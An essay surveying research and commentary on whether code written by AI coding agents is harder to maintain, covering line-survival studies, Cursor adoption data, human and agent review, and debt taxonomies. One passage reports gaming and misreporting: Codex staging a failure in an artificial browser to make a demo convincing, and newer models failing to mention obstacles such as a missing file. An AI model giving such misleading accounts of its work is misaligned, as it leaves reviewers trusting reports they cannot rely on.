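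Rahman and colleagues tested the idea on 2,802 merged pull requests, about half of them by agents, in 215 repositories. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reports that within two weeks, later commits had changed 8.3% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, 12.0% of Devin's lines and 9.6% of the lines written by people. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed 28.0% of the lines from all the agents combined and 34.5% of those written by people.

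These percentages give every pull request the same weight. Rahman and colleagues imagine a project where one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody changes. The share of code that has changed is 91% when weighted by lines but only 1% when weighted by pull requests. In the real data, when every line counted equally, the agents' advantage was no longer statistically significant.

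*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* compared 508 whole files that agents had created with 508 that people had created in the same 100 repositories. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits as the human files, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Agents made 7% of the later changes to the human files and more than twice that share of the later changes to the agents' files.

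The reasons for the changes also differed. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the later commits to agents' files and 16.8% of those to human files, while new features made up 21.8% and 15.1%, respectively. The smaller share of bug fixes may mean that the agents' files were sound, but the study also suggests that people may not have used some of them, or may have avoided code they found hard to understand. Programmers may also have written the most critical files themselves. The study left out Codex because its commits don't identify it by name.

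Xia and Miller reached a less favourable result. They followed every line that people and agents added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Overall, agents' lines were not significantly more likely to change than human lines in the same project. But bug fixes and other corrections changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). The absolute difference was small. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

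Corrections were also more common in projects with more agent code. When the agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. That would raise a project's share of corrections from 20% of commits to about 21.3%.

The results varied greatly between projects, and review may be part of the reason. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests a project merged without review, its agent-written lines changed about 6% more often relative to its human-written lines. This fits Marcus's warning about people who accept code without reading it. But it is only a correlation, and the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested explained 6% of the variation between projects.

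The studies may disagree about bug fixes partly because they have to guess each commit's purpose, usually from its description. For example, Rahman and colleagues' keyword rules counted "auth" as a sign of security work, but those letters also appear in "Co-authored-by", the label agents add to their commits. When the rules also matched parts of words, preventive work such as security and testing seemed to make up 29.7% of changes to agents' code and 18.8% of changes to human code. When the rules matched only whole words, the shares were 3.9% and 3.5%.

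*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* tried 88 combinations of analysis choices on one dataset. It found almost no evidence that people have to change code from Copilot and similar agents sooner than human code. For Devin, the result depended on the statistical method. In comparisons across projects, 15 of 22 analyses showed its code changing sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent, but only 3 did when they accounted for single commits often changing many lines of the same project.

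When the follow-up applied Xia and Miller's method to its own data, it also found no significant overall difference, but whether agents' code needed more corrections depended on how the researchers sorted the commits. Another study described in the follow-up, by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, gives Xia and Miller some support. It found that the odds of needing a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests. So it seems fairly clear that AI code doesn't get rewritten unusually fast, and plausible that it needs somewhat more bug fixes.

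### What happened to projects that adopted Cursor

Even if AI code is no worse line by line, a project that uses AI can end up with more debt because it produces more code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) therefore studied whole projects. It used `.cursorrules` and similar files to find 806 repositories that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar repositories that showed no sign of Cursor.

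Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed. Suppose the number of analyser warnings rises from 1,000 to 1,500 in a project that adopts Cursor, and from 1,000 to 1,150 in similar projects over the same months. The estimated effect of Cursor is then about 30% more warnings (1,500 ÷ 1,150). The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. Nobody can check that directly, but the groups had changed in similar ways in the months before adoption.

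| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | no |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | yes |
| Analyser warnings | +30.3% | yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | no |
| Complexity of the whole code base | +41.6% | yes |

Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month. That gain was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

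Much of the rise in warnings seems to come from the larger amount of code. When He and colleagues modelled the growth of the code base separately, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. It still added about 9% to complexity, so the code also seems to have been somewhat more complicated than usual.

He and colleagues also found that projects slowed down after their warnings and complexity had risen. But debt alone probably hadn't cancelled the gain in speed, since the researchers estimate that complexity would have to grow roughly threefold to do that. They think it likely that many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less, which would also explain why the gain vanished so quickly.

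A settings file doesn't show how much a team used Cursor, and many projects in the comparison group probably used Copilot or ChatGPT. Both would tend to hide an effect. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits. The median project had only three contributors, and most projects had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

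A later study of coding agents, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), found a lasting gain in speed only in projects that had not already used an AI code editor. Projects that had used one made 16% to 28% more commits at first, but about 35% fewer than expected after six months. Maintainability risks rose in both groups.

### How upkeep grows with output

These studies count warnings, commits and changed lines, but they don't record how many hours anyone spent on the code. That is typical of the field. Of the 24 studies in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, 12 looked at maintainability or related properties, and these also generally relied on patterns in the code. The controlled tests of later changes come closer to measuring maintenance work, but they cover only one or two further changes.

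A planned study could provide a better comparison with human code. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to return old projects to their state before a human fix and have agents write the fix again. The study will use only fixes from before 2021, when hardly any code came from AI, and will compare the human and agent versions over successive releases. Despite its title, the paper has no results yet, and its measures of debt will again come from automatic analysers.

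Without data on effort, people have used arithmetic instead. In May 2026 the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, by the software consultant James Shore. Shore points out that total upkeep is the amount of code multiplied by the upkeep each piece needs. A team that writes twice as much code with the same upkeep per piece therefore has twice as much upkeep, or four times as much if each piece also takes twice as much work to maintain. To write code twice as fast without increasing total upkeep, the team has to halve the upkeep per piece.

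Shore assumes that each month of writing code needs 10 days of upkeep in the first year and 5 days in every later year. Both figures are plausible guesses. In his model, if AI doubles a team's output in the team's fourth year, the team is back to its earlier pace after 19 months. If the AI's code also needs twice the upkeep, the gain lasts only five months.

A simpler illustration, with invented numbers, shows where this comes from. A team has 100 working days a month. One unit of features is what it can build in one day without AI, and every unit adds 0.02 days of upkeep to each later month. In the first month the team builds 100 units. These need 2 days of upkeep in the second month, so the team has 98 days left and builds 98 units. Each month's output is 98% of the last, so after *t* months it is

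100 × 0.98^*t*.

Now suppose AI lets the team build two units a day, with the same upkeep per unit. It builds 200 units in the first month, which need 4 days of upkeep in the second. That leaves 96 days, enough for 192 units. Output starts twice as high but falls twice as fast:

200 × 0.96^*t*.

If the AI's code needs only half the upkeep, 0.01 days per unit, maintaining the 200 units takes 2 days of the second month. Monthly output is then 200 × 0.98^*t*, always double the output without AI.

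| Months since the start | Monthly output without AI | With AI, same upkeep per unit | With AI, half the upkeep per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 12 | 78 | 123 | 157 |
| 24 | 62 | 75 | 123 |
| 34 | 50 | 50 | 101 |
| 60 | 30 | 17 | 60 |

If each unit needs the same upkeep, the faster team's monthly output falls below that of the team without AI after about 34 months. By then the faster team has built about 3,750 units and the other team 2,480. Both totals approach 5,000, because upkeep on 5,000 units takes 100 days a month and leaves no time to build anything new. The faster team always has the larger total and loses only the ability to keep building at the same pace. That could be worthwhile for a start-up that must have a product before its money runs out.

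This makes Shore's phrase "permanent indenture" seem too strong for a team that keeps using AI, though it fits one that stops. If the faster team stops after a year, it has 1,936 units to maintain and its output falls from 123 units a month to 61, while a team that never used AI would still be building 78.

The model's result depends on the assumption that no code is ever retired. If both teams could retire 1% of their existing features each month without any work, and no longer had to maintain them, the slower team's output would level off at about 33 units a month and the faster team's at 40. The faster team would never fall behind. Real teams also leave some bugs unfixed, hire more people or rewrite the program. But upkeep per unit may rise as a program grows and its parts become entangled, or as the team loses its understanding of the code.

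The model also assumes that AI speeds up only new work. Shore mentions in a postscript that AI might speed up maintenance too, even if the code is no easier to maintain. In the illustration, an agent that does upkeep twice as fast has the same effect as code that needs half as much upkeep, so a team could keep its doubled output without improving the code's design. Agents already do some of this work in Xia and Miller's repositories, where they made close to half of the bug-fix changes to lines that agents had written, and people made the rest.

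## How AI companies and programmers answer the argument

Nobody prominent seems to have replied to Marcus's post by name. The public answers address the claim, and some are older than the post. Few deny that agents can write code that works but is badly built. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who joined Anthropic in May 2026, thinks programmers who use agents well can become far more than ten times as productive. Yet he finds the agents' code bloated, repetitive and brittle, and said that "it works, but it's just really gross", according to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*.

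People disagree more about the remedy. Some want a person to check the code, some want other agents to check it, and some think bad code matters less now that an agent can quickly replace it.

### Keeping a person responsible

In February 2026 Brockman published rules for how OpenAI's engineers should work with agents. Under the heading "Say no to slop", he wrote that a human must be accountable for any code the company merges, and that reviewers should hold AI-written code to the same standard as human-written code. OpenAI would not need these rules if passing the tests were enough, so Brockman and Marcus largely agree on this point.

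Managers of the two best-known coding agents take the same position. In *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*, a Wall Street Journal article, Mims (2026) quotes Rohan Varma, who leads the Codex team at OpenAI: "If you assume it will work out of the box, it probably won't." Varma said human engineers are ultimately responsible for reviewing AI-generated code for critical systems. Catherine Wu, head of product for Claude Code, likewise said the human "still has the end responsibility".

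A software architect who commented under Marcus's post doubled or tripled their output by constantly correcting their AI agent. But they relied on many years of experience, and they could not say who will make the corrections once people like them retire.

Reading code is also a poor substitute for writing it. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes a senior engineer whose AI-written features twice crashed his company's product. The engineer said that code someone else wrote is "famously hard" to understand, so people are tempted to skip the review when everybody is trying to work faster. He has gone back to writing most of his code by hand.

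A programmer who had recently returned from management commented under Newport's article about fixing a difficult bug with Claude Fable and then spending several days checking the code. It passed a strict review by colleagues with only a few adjustments, but a week later the programmer could barely explain the fix to a manager. Other commenters, mostly working on new projects, had no such trouble, and people who comment on an article about discontent with AI are hardly a fair sample. Still, the case shows that a careful review can find code acceptable and leave the reviewer barely able to explain it.

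Reviewers also have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company met that goal in ten months. By April 2026 it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

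Suppose the company used to open 100 pull requests a month and now opens 310. People used to comment on 39 of them and now comment on about 65, so they do more reviewing. But the number that no person reviews has risen from 11 to about 99.

This had no visible effect on quality. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures do not capture maintainability. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

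The evidence from public GitHub projects is less alarming. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's went unreviewed. Their figures also imply that a person helped review about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. The reviews differed more in content. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human work.

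Reviewers say they are stricter with AI code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If doubts remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one. Reviewers may behave differently in practice. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as either human or AI. The label had no statistically detectable effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Agents that write needlessly complicated code may therefore make their mistakes harder to catch.

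Reviewers short of time often rely on the agent's own account of its work. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a convincing video from Codex that appeared to show a feature working before a change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that Codex had staged the failure in an artificial browser environment. That happened with an older model, but the problem persists. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two tests its newest models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

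### Letting agents enforce quality

Martin Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, concludes from these difficulties that companies should stop requiring human review. In his view, a person who reviews an agent's code approves it because it looks right and the tests pass, so the approval gives no real assurance. Faster agents make the queue longer and the reviews more superficial. He proposes that independent agents review each change. People would step in when the agents are unsure, or for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally responsible.

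Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied supports Monperrus's prediction about the queue. Monperrus has weaker evidence that agents can take over the reviewing. He cites studies in which models wrote review comments about as good as trained reviewers', but he also relies on SWE-bench, where agents resolve over 80% of the tasks. A high resolve rate shows that agents can pass hidden tests, which Marcus argues isn't enough. Monperrus also acknowledges that a model may overlook in review the same kinds of flaws that it introduces when writing code.

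OpenAI has tried something close to his proposal. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how a team at the company built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote the program, its tests, its documentation and the tools for managing the project. The team began in late August 2025 with three engineers and later grew to seven. In five months it merged about 1,500 pull requests and produced roughly a million lines. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

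That is about 670 lines per pull request. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have to read more than 2,300 lines a day. The team therefore made human review optional. Codex reviews its own change, has other agents review it, and revises it until they all approve. It often merges the change itself.

To keep the program in order, the team divided each area of the product into fixed layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and allowed dependencies between them in only one direction. Linters, programs that check source code against rules without running it, reject any change that breaks this order. Codex wrote the linters too, and their error messages include instructions the agent can use to fix the problem. Other rules limit the size of files and standardise names. A company could enforce such rules on human programmers, but Lopopolo thinks people might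 find them pedantic.

In the online shop, one layer might calculate prices and a later one draw the web page. The page can use the price calculation, but a linter would reject a price calculation that used anything from the page. This keeps the price code from depending on the page, but it does not stop an agent from doing the price arithmetic inside the page's code, because that creates no forbidden dependency. The shop would then still have trouble adding a phone app.

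OpenAI's team had a similar problem. In *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, Lopopolo told the podcast host Aakash about a feature for running tasks on a schedule, which a designer had built with Codex. At one point the scheduler was in the part of the program that draws the screen. Lopopolo saw that he would regret this later, and the team removed the feature. He blames the mistake on the engineers, who had not yet written down all their requirements for maintainable code. His explanation is fair, but someone had to recognise the bad design before anyone could write a rule against it.

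The rules also did not stop the code from getting worse over time. Codex copied patterns it found in the project, including poor ones, much as the agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments copied security flaws. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". When they could no longer keep up, they wrote a set of "golden principles", such as using a shared function instead of writing a new one. Agents now regularly search the code for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in less than a minute. These searches continue as the program grows, unlike a one-off request for clean code.

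Lopopolo acknowledges that the arrangement depends on heavy investment in one project, and that nobody knows whether the architecture of a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years. He also told Aakash that a team could not expect good results from working this way in an existing code base.

In July 2026 the technology publication Every reported on what happens elsewhere in OpenAI, where code written by agents reaches shared systems. In its best example, an agent running on a researcher's laptop while the researcher slept detected that a data export had failed, found the cause and had the data ready by morning, without help from the engineer on call. But Emma Tang, who runs the company's data platform, said that pull requests to her team had risen five- to tenfold in a year and that reliability problems had grown too, from late data to dashboards that fail to load.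 Many of the people submitting the code are not programmers. When something breaks, they often can't help, because they don't fully understand what they submitted. Tang said that nobody except her team owns it anymore.

One team at OpenAI checks code in several layers. Codex helps the author test and document a change, and then a separate Codex bot reviews it. For large or risky changes, the team sends in more agents, sometimes over a dozen. People still look at every pull request. Venkat Venkataramani, who runs the company's infrastructure, compares the checks to filters in a stormwater system and suggests that ten of them would eventually produce clean water.

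How much OpenAI's filters would catch together depends on how different they are. If each of ten filters independently caught half of the bad changes, only about one in 1,000 would get through (0.5¹⁰). But if 5% of bad changes had flaws that none of the filters could detect, perhaps because they all run on related models, at least 5% would get through however many filters OpenAI added. Venkataramani expects today's volume of code to look small before long. If it grew 100 times, that 5% would be five times as many bad changes as the agents write today. Tang wants review agents that apply the expertise of the team whose system is affected. These might help because they would look for different things.

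Neither account measures what Marcus is worried about. Lopopolo gives the number of lines, pull requests and users, and an estimate of the time saved, but no defect rate or comparison with a similar program written by people. Every's account relies on interviews, so it gives no count of the reliability problems, and some of them may come from the growth in use rather than bad code. Both accounts also concern private code that no outsider has examined. To find out whether the agents' clean-up keeps the code maintainable, someone would have to measure how long later changes take, ideally when made by engineers who are new to the program.

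Review by agents may also involve less discussion than review by people. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 85% to 87% of the reviews that agents start on GitHub end after the first comment. When a person reviews another person's code, the conversation more often leads to a related change. That could mean that agents' comments are less useful or concern smaller matters.

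### Treating code as cheap to replace

A more radical answer is that Marcus's last two properties matter less than they used to. Programmers valued maintainable code because code took so long to write. Lopopolo told Aakash that companies had organised themselves around code as the most expensive thing they make, and that agents have made it trivial to generate. He compares a product's written requirements to source code and the finished app to the output of a compiler, which few programmers read.

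His example is a feature that lets users teach an agent about their work. A product manager wrote the requirements as a text document, and the team discussed them at the start of a week. By the end of that week the manager had a working version, without having talked to the engineers, and customers got it the week after.

Willison gives a related example from May 2026. A team had moved its phone apps to a different framework, reasoning that it could move them back if the change proved a mistake. A choice of framework used to commit a company for years. If agents can reverse such choices with little effort, a poor architectural decision does less harm. Teams that can retire old code easily would also avoid much of the maintenance work in Shore's calculation.

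The Trail of Bits essay describes a historical version of this argument, which its author heard from people at a conference for AI engineers. When languages like C replaced assembly, the low-level instructions of a particular machine, some programmers objected to losing control, and they were wrong. An important weakness of the comparison is that ordinary English settles much less about what a program does than C does. A C compiler has to follow the definition of the language, so wherever that definition settles what a program does, two good compilers produce programs that behave the same. If the shop's requirements, written in English, don't mention a €20 voucher on a €15 order, an agent that builds the shop twice may refund the difference the first time and cancel it the second.

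The tests would therefore have to cover everything that users and other programs rely on. Patel and colleagues' experiment suggests this is hard, because some rebuilt functions passed the existing tests but still caused later changes to fail. The overall loss was small, but the experiment replaced only a few functions, not a whole product.

Old programs also contain years of small repairs that are not in any requirements document. In November 2026 Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, on several attempts to rewrite it in Rust with AI. Stenberg wrote that curl had gained a little over 200 bug fixes that none of the rewrites had, and that in another month it would have about 200 more. An agent could presumably copy those fixes too, but only while somebody keeps finding and fixing the bugs in the original.

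Lopopolo's own example depended on good architecture. He said the manager could safely add the feature because the program consisted of separate modules with clear boundaries, each with a realistic stand-in for tests. In a tangled program, an agent asked to replace one part might have to change many others. Easy replacement therefore makes the boundaries between modules more important, even if it may make the code inside them less so.

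In *Coding is NOT solved*, Alex Ewerlöf (2026) replies that writing code was never the main expense of software, because most of the cost comes from maintaining it and keeping it reliable and secure. He names four kinds of software whose code nobody strictly needs to read: personal tools, prototypes, throwaway automation whose results are easy to check, and software meant to do harm. Mistakes are tolerable in the first three, but not in software for hospitals, banks and power plants. He also argues that nobody can be responsible for code they don't understand.

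Ewerlöf says that how closely a person should read the code depends on how many people a failure would affect, whether the rest of the system can contain it, and how quickly somebody would notice. This is more useful than a general rule for or against reading code. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer who writes as "roon" has predicted that programmers will soon stop reviewing code by hand, and that AI bugs will sometimes bring down whole systems but people will eventually fix them. Fixing bugs after a failure may be acceptable for an internal dashboard, but the users of a hospital system would suffer the consequences before anyone found the bug.

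Marcus also claims that coding will be among the last things the current generation of models takes over. This is much less convincing, because agents already complete long programming tasks that would have been far beyond them two years ago. His argument about maintenance doesn't depend on this claim, since it would apply to any code that nobody understands, whoever wrote it.

### Critics who go further than Marcus

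George Hotz, a programmer and hacker, believes that the adoption of coding agents will be one of the most damaging mistakes in the history of software. In May 2026 he wrote in *The Eternal Sloptember*, on his blog *the singularity is nearer*, that he was now in the "LeCun/Marcus camp" on language models, though he did not fully endorse all their ideas. Yann LeCun is an AI researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to real intelligence. Hotz goes further than Marcus, who only told coders to beware, and thinks that models of this kind will never be able to program.

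George Hotz had used AI agents for six months, including to write parts of tinygrad, his machine learning library. He found that they made fast progress at the start but never quite finished the job. He often suspected that he would have done it better and faster by hand, though he didn't measure this. A paper by He and colleagues cites a field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with the AI tools of early 2025. But in the paper's own, more recent data, developers who had used AI heavily for months produced about 1.5 times as many pull requests.

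Marcus's most interesting argument is that AI code is still broken, but in ways that are "getting harder and harder to detect". If so, review becomes less useful as models improve. Code with well-hidden flaws looks the same as code with fewer flaws, so programmers can't tell which they have from impressions alone. Tests that the agent has never seen can help. Endor Labs' benchmark uses such tests for security, and its results suggest that newer models make fewer security mistakes.

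Hotz expects large organisations to suffer most. The good programmers he knows have learned to recognise slop and still read nearly every line. He says weaker programmers lack that check and now produce ten times as much. Marcus gives a similar warning about inexperienced vibe coders, and OpenAI's data platform team seems to face a similar problem. Nobody has tested whether the effect is as large as Hotz believes.

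Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher are less sweeping. They built Pi, the program at the core of OpenClaw, and Marcus had given his strongest warning to OpenClaw's devotees. Three weeks after his post, they told Mims that AI was flooding the world with "vibe slop", software that people create by prompting, without the hard work of designing and testing it. Both use AI for drudge work in their own projects. Zechner expects many start-ups that depend on vibe coding to fail, because a successful start-up soon has a large program to improve, and agents are better at writing new code.

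The company data support him on that point. He and his colleagues found that developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

Zechner's main example is Claude Code, which he calls one of the most broken pieces of software he has ever used. He blames its flickering screen and heavy memory use on the developers' use of AI. Wu replied that the flicker came from the team moving fast and putting new features first, and that Anthropic has largely fixed it. Both could be right, because AI lets a team move that fast. Claude Code is also an awkward example for the critics because its faults evidently haven't driven many users away. People use it far more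 than they did a year earlier.

### Debt in code, in understanding and in recorded intent

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, thinks the discussion focuses too much on code. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), she describes a team of students who built a product quickly with AI and got stuck in the eighth week. Simple changes broke things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, none of them could explain why they had made certain decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

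Storey therefore distinguishes three kinds of debt. Technical debt is in the code and makes it hard to change. Cognitive debt is in people and grows when a team loses its shared understanding of how the system works. Intent debt is in the documents and other records that should explain the system's purpose, the limits it must stay within and the reasons for its design. It grows when those explanations are missing or out of date.

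The shop could have all three kinds of debt. It has technical debt if the rule that discounts exclude gift cards sits in seven files, cognitive debt if nobody on the team remembers the rule, and intent debt if nobody wrote down that the shop's contract with the gift-card company requires it. An agent could eliminate the technical debt by moving the rule into a single file. But a year later, another agent could remove the rule because a customer complained about it, without any test failing or anyone objecting.

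Code with all four properties on Marcus's list can therefore still be risky to change. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt while cognitive and intent debt grow, because people learn about code by writing it, even when it is messy. In *Fragments*, the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) is "a bit bemused" by the growing number of debt metaphors but thinks the division into these three kinds makes sense. So far the division rests mostly on cases and on older research into how programmers work, and nobody has an established way to measure cognitive or intent debt.

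The four answers deal with different debts:

| Answer | Debt in code | Debt in understanding | Debt in recorded intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks every change | Reduces it while reviewers have time | Reduces it somewhat | Little effect unless reviewers ask for reasons |
| Agents enforce quality | Reduces what rules and review agents can recognise | Probably increases it | Reduces it if people state their reasons |
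| Teams replace code instead of maintaining it | Makes it matter less | Assumes that people need less understanding | Depends on having very little of it |
| Programmers write or closely read the code | Reduces it | Reduces it most | Little effect by itself |

Human review spreads some understanding of the code, which is partly why Storey recommends it. But reviewers may still understand little, as with the programmer who could not explain a bug fix after days of checking it. Storey also recommends that developers explain to one another code they did not write, and suggests that a team could understand a feature better by having an agent build it again in a different way. Lopopolo's argument leaves out this use of easily produced code.

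Some programmers think this much understanding is unnecessary, since managers have always had to trust work they could not follow in detail. But a manager can usually ask the person who did the work. When Tang's engineers at OpenAI ask whoever made a broken change about it, that person often doesn't know either.

Lopopolo's team does the most to record what the code is meant to do. Codex can't use a decision that exists only in a chat or in somebody's head, so the engineers keep plans, design decisions and known technical debt in the same repository as the code. An agent regularly looks for documents that no longer match how the code behaves and proposes corrections. This keeps the documents accurate, but a mismatch doesn't show whether the document or the code is wrong. If somebody had removed the gift-card rule from the code by mistake, an agent that updated the document to match would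 delete the only record that the rule should be there.

Storey has had such a mismatch in her own work. In *Cognitive Tours* (November 2026), she presents a tool that helps teams record the reasons behind their software. While preparing it for a course, she made more than 20 commits with AI in one evening and recorded none of the decisions. The next day the tool flagged that one of them contradicted a written decision that still counted as valid. A new colleague who trusted the record would have believed the opposite of what the code did. The code was right and the record was out of date, but only Storey could know that. The tool prompted her for her decision and the reasons for it, and she wrote the new record herself some days later. She found the work tedious, though it helped her pick up the project again after a break of some weeks. She has not yet tested whether the tool helps anyone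 else.
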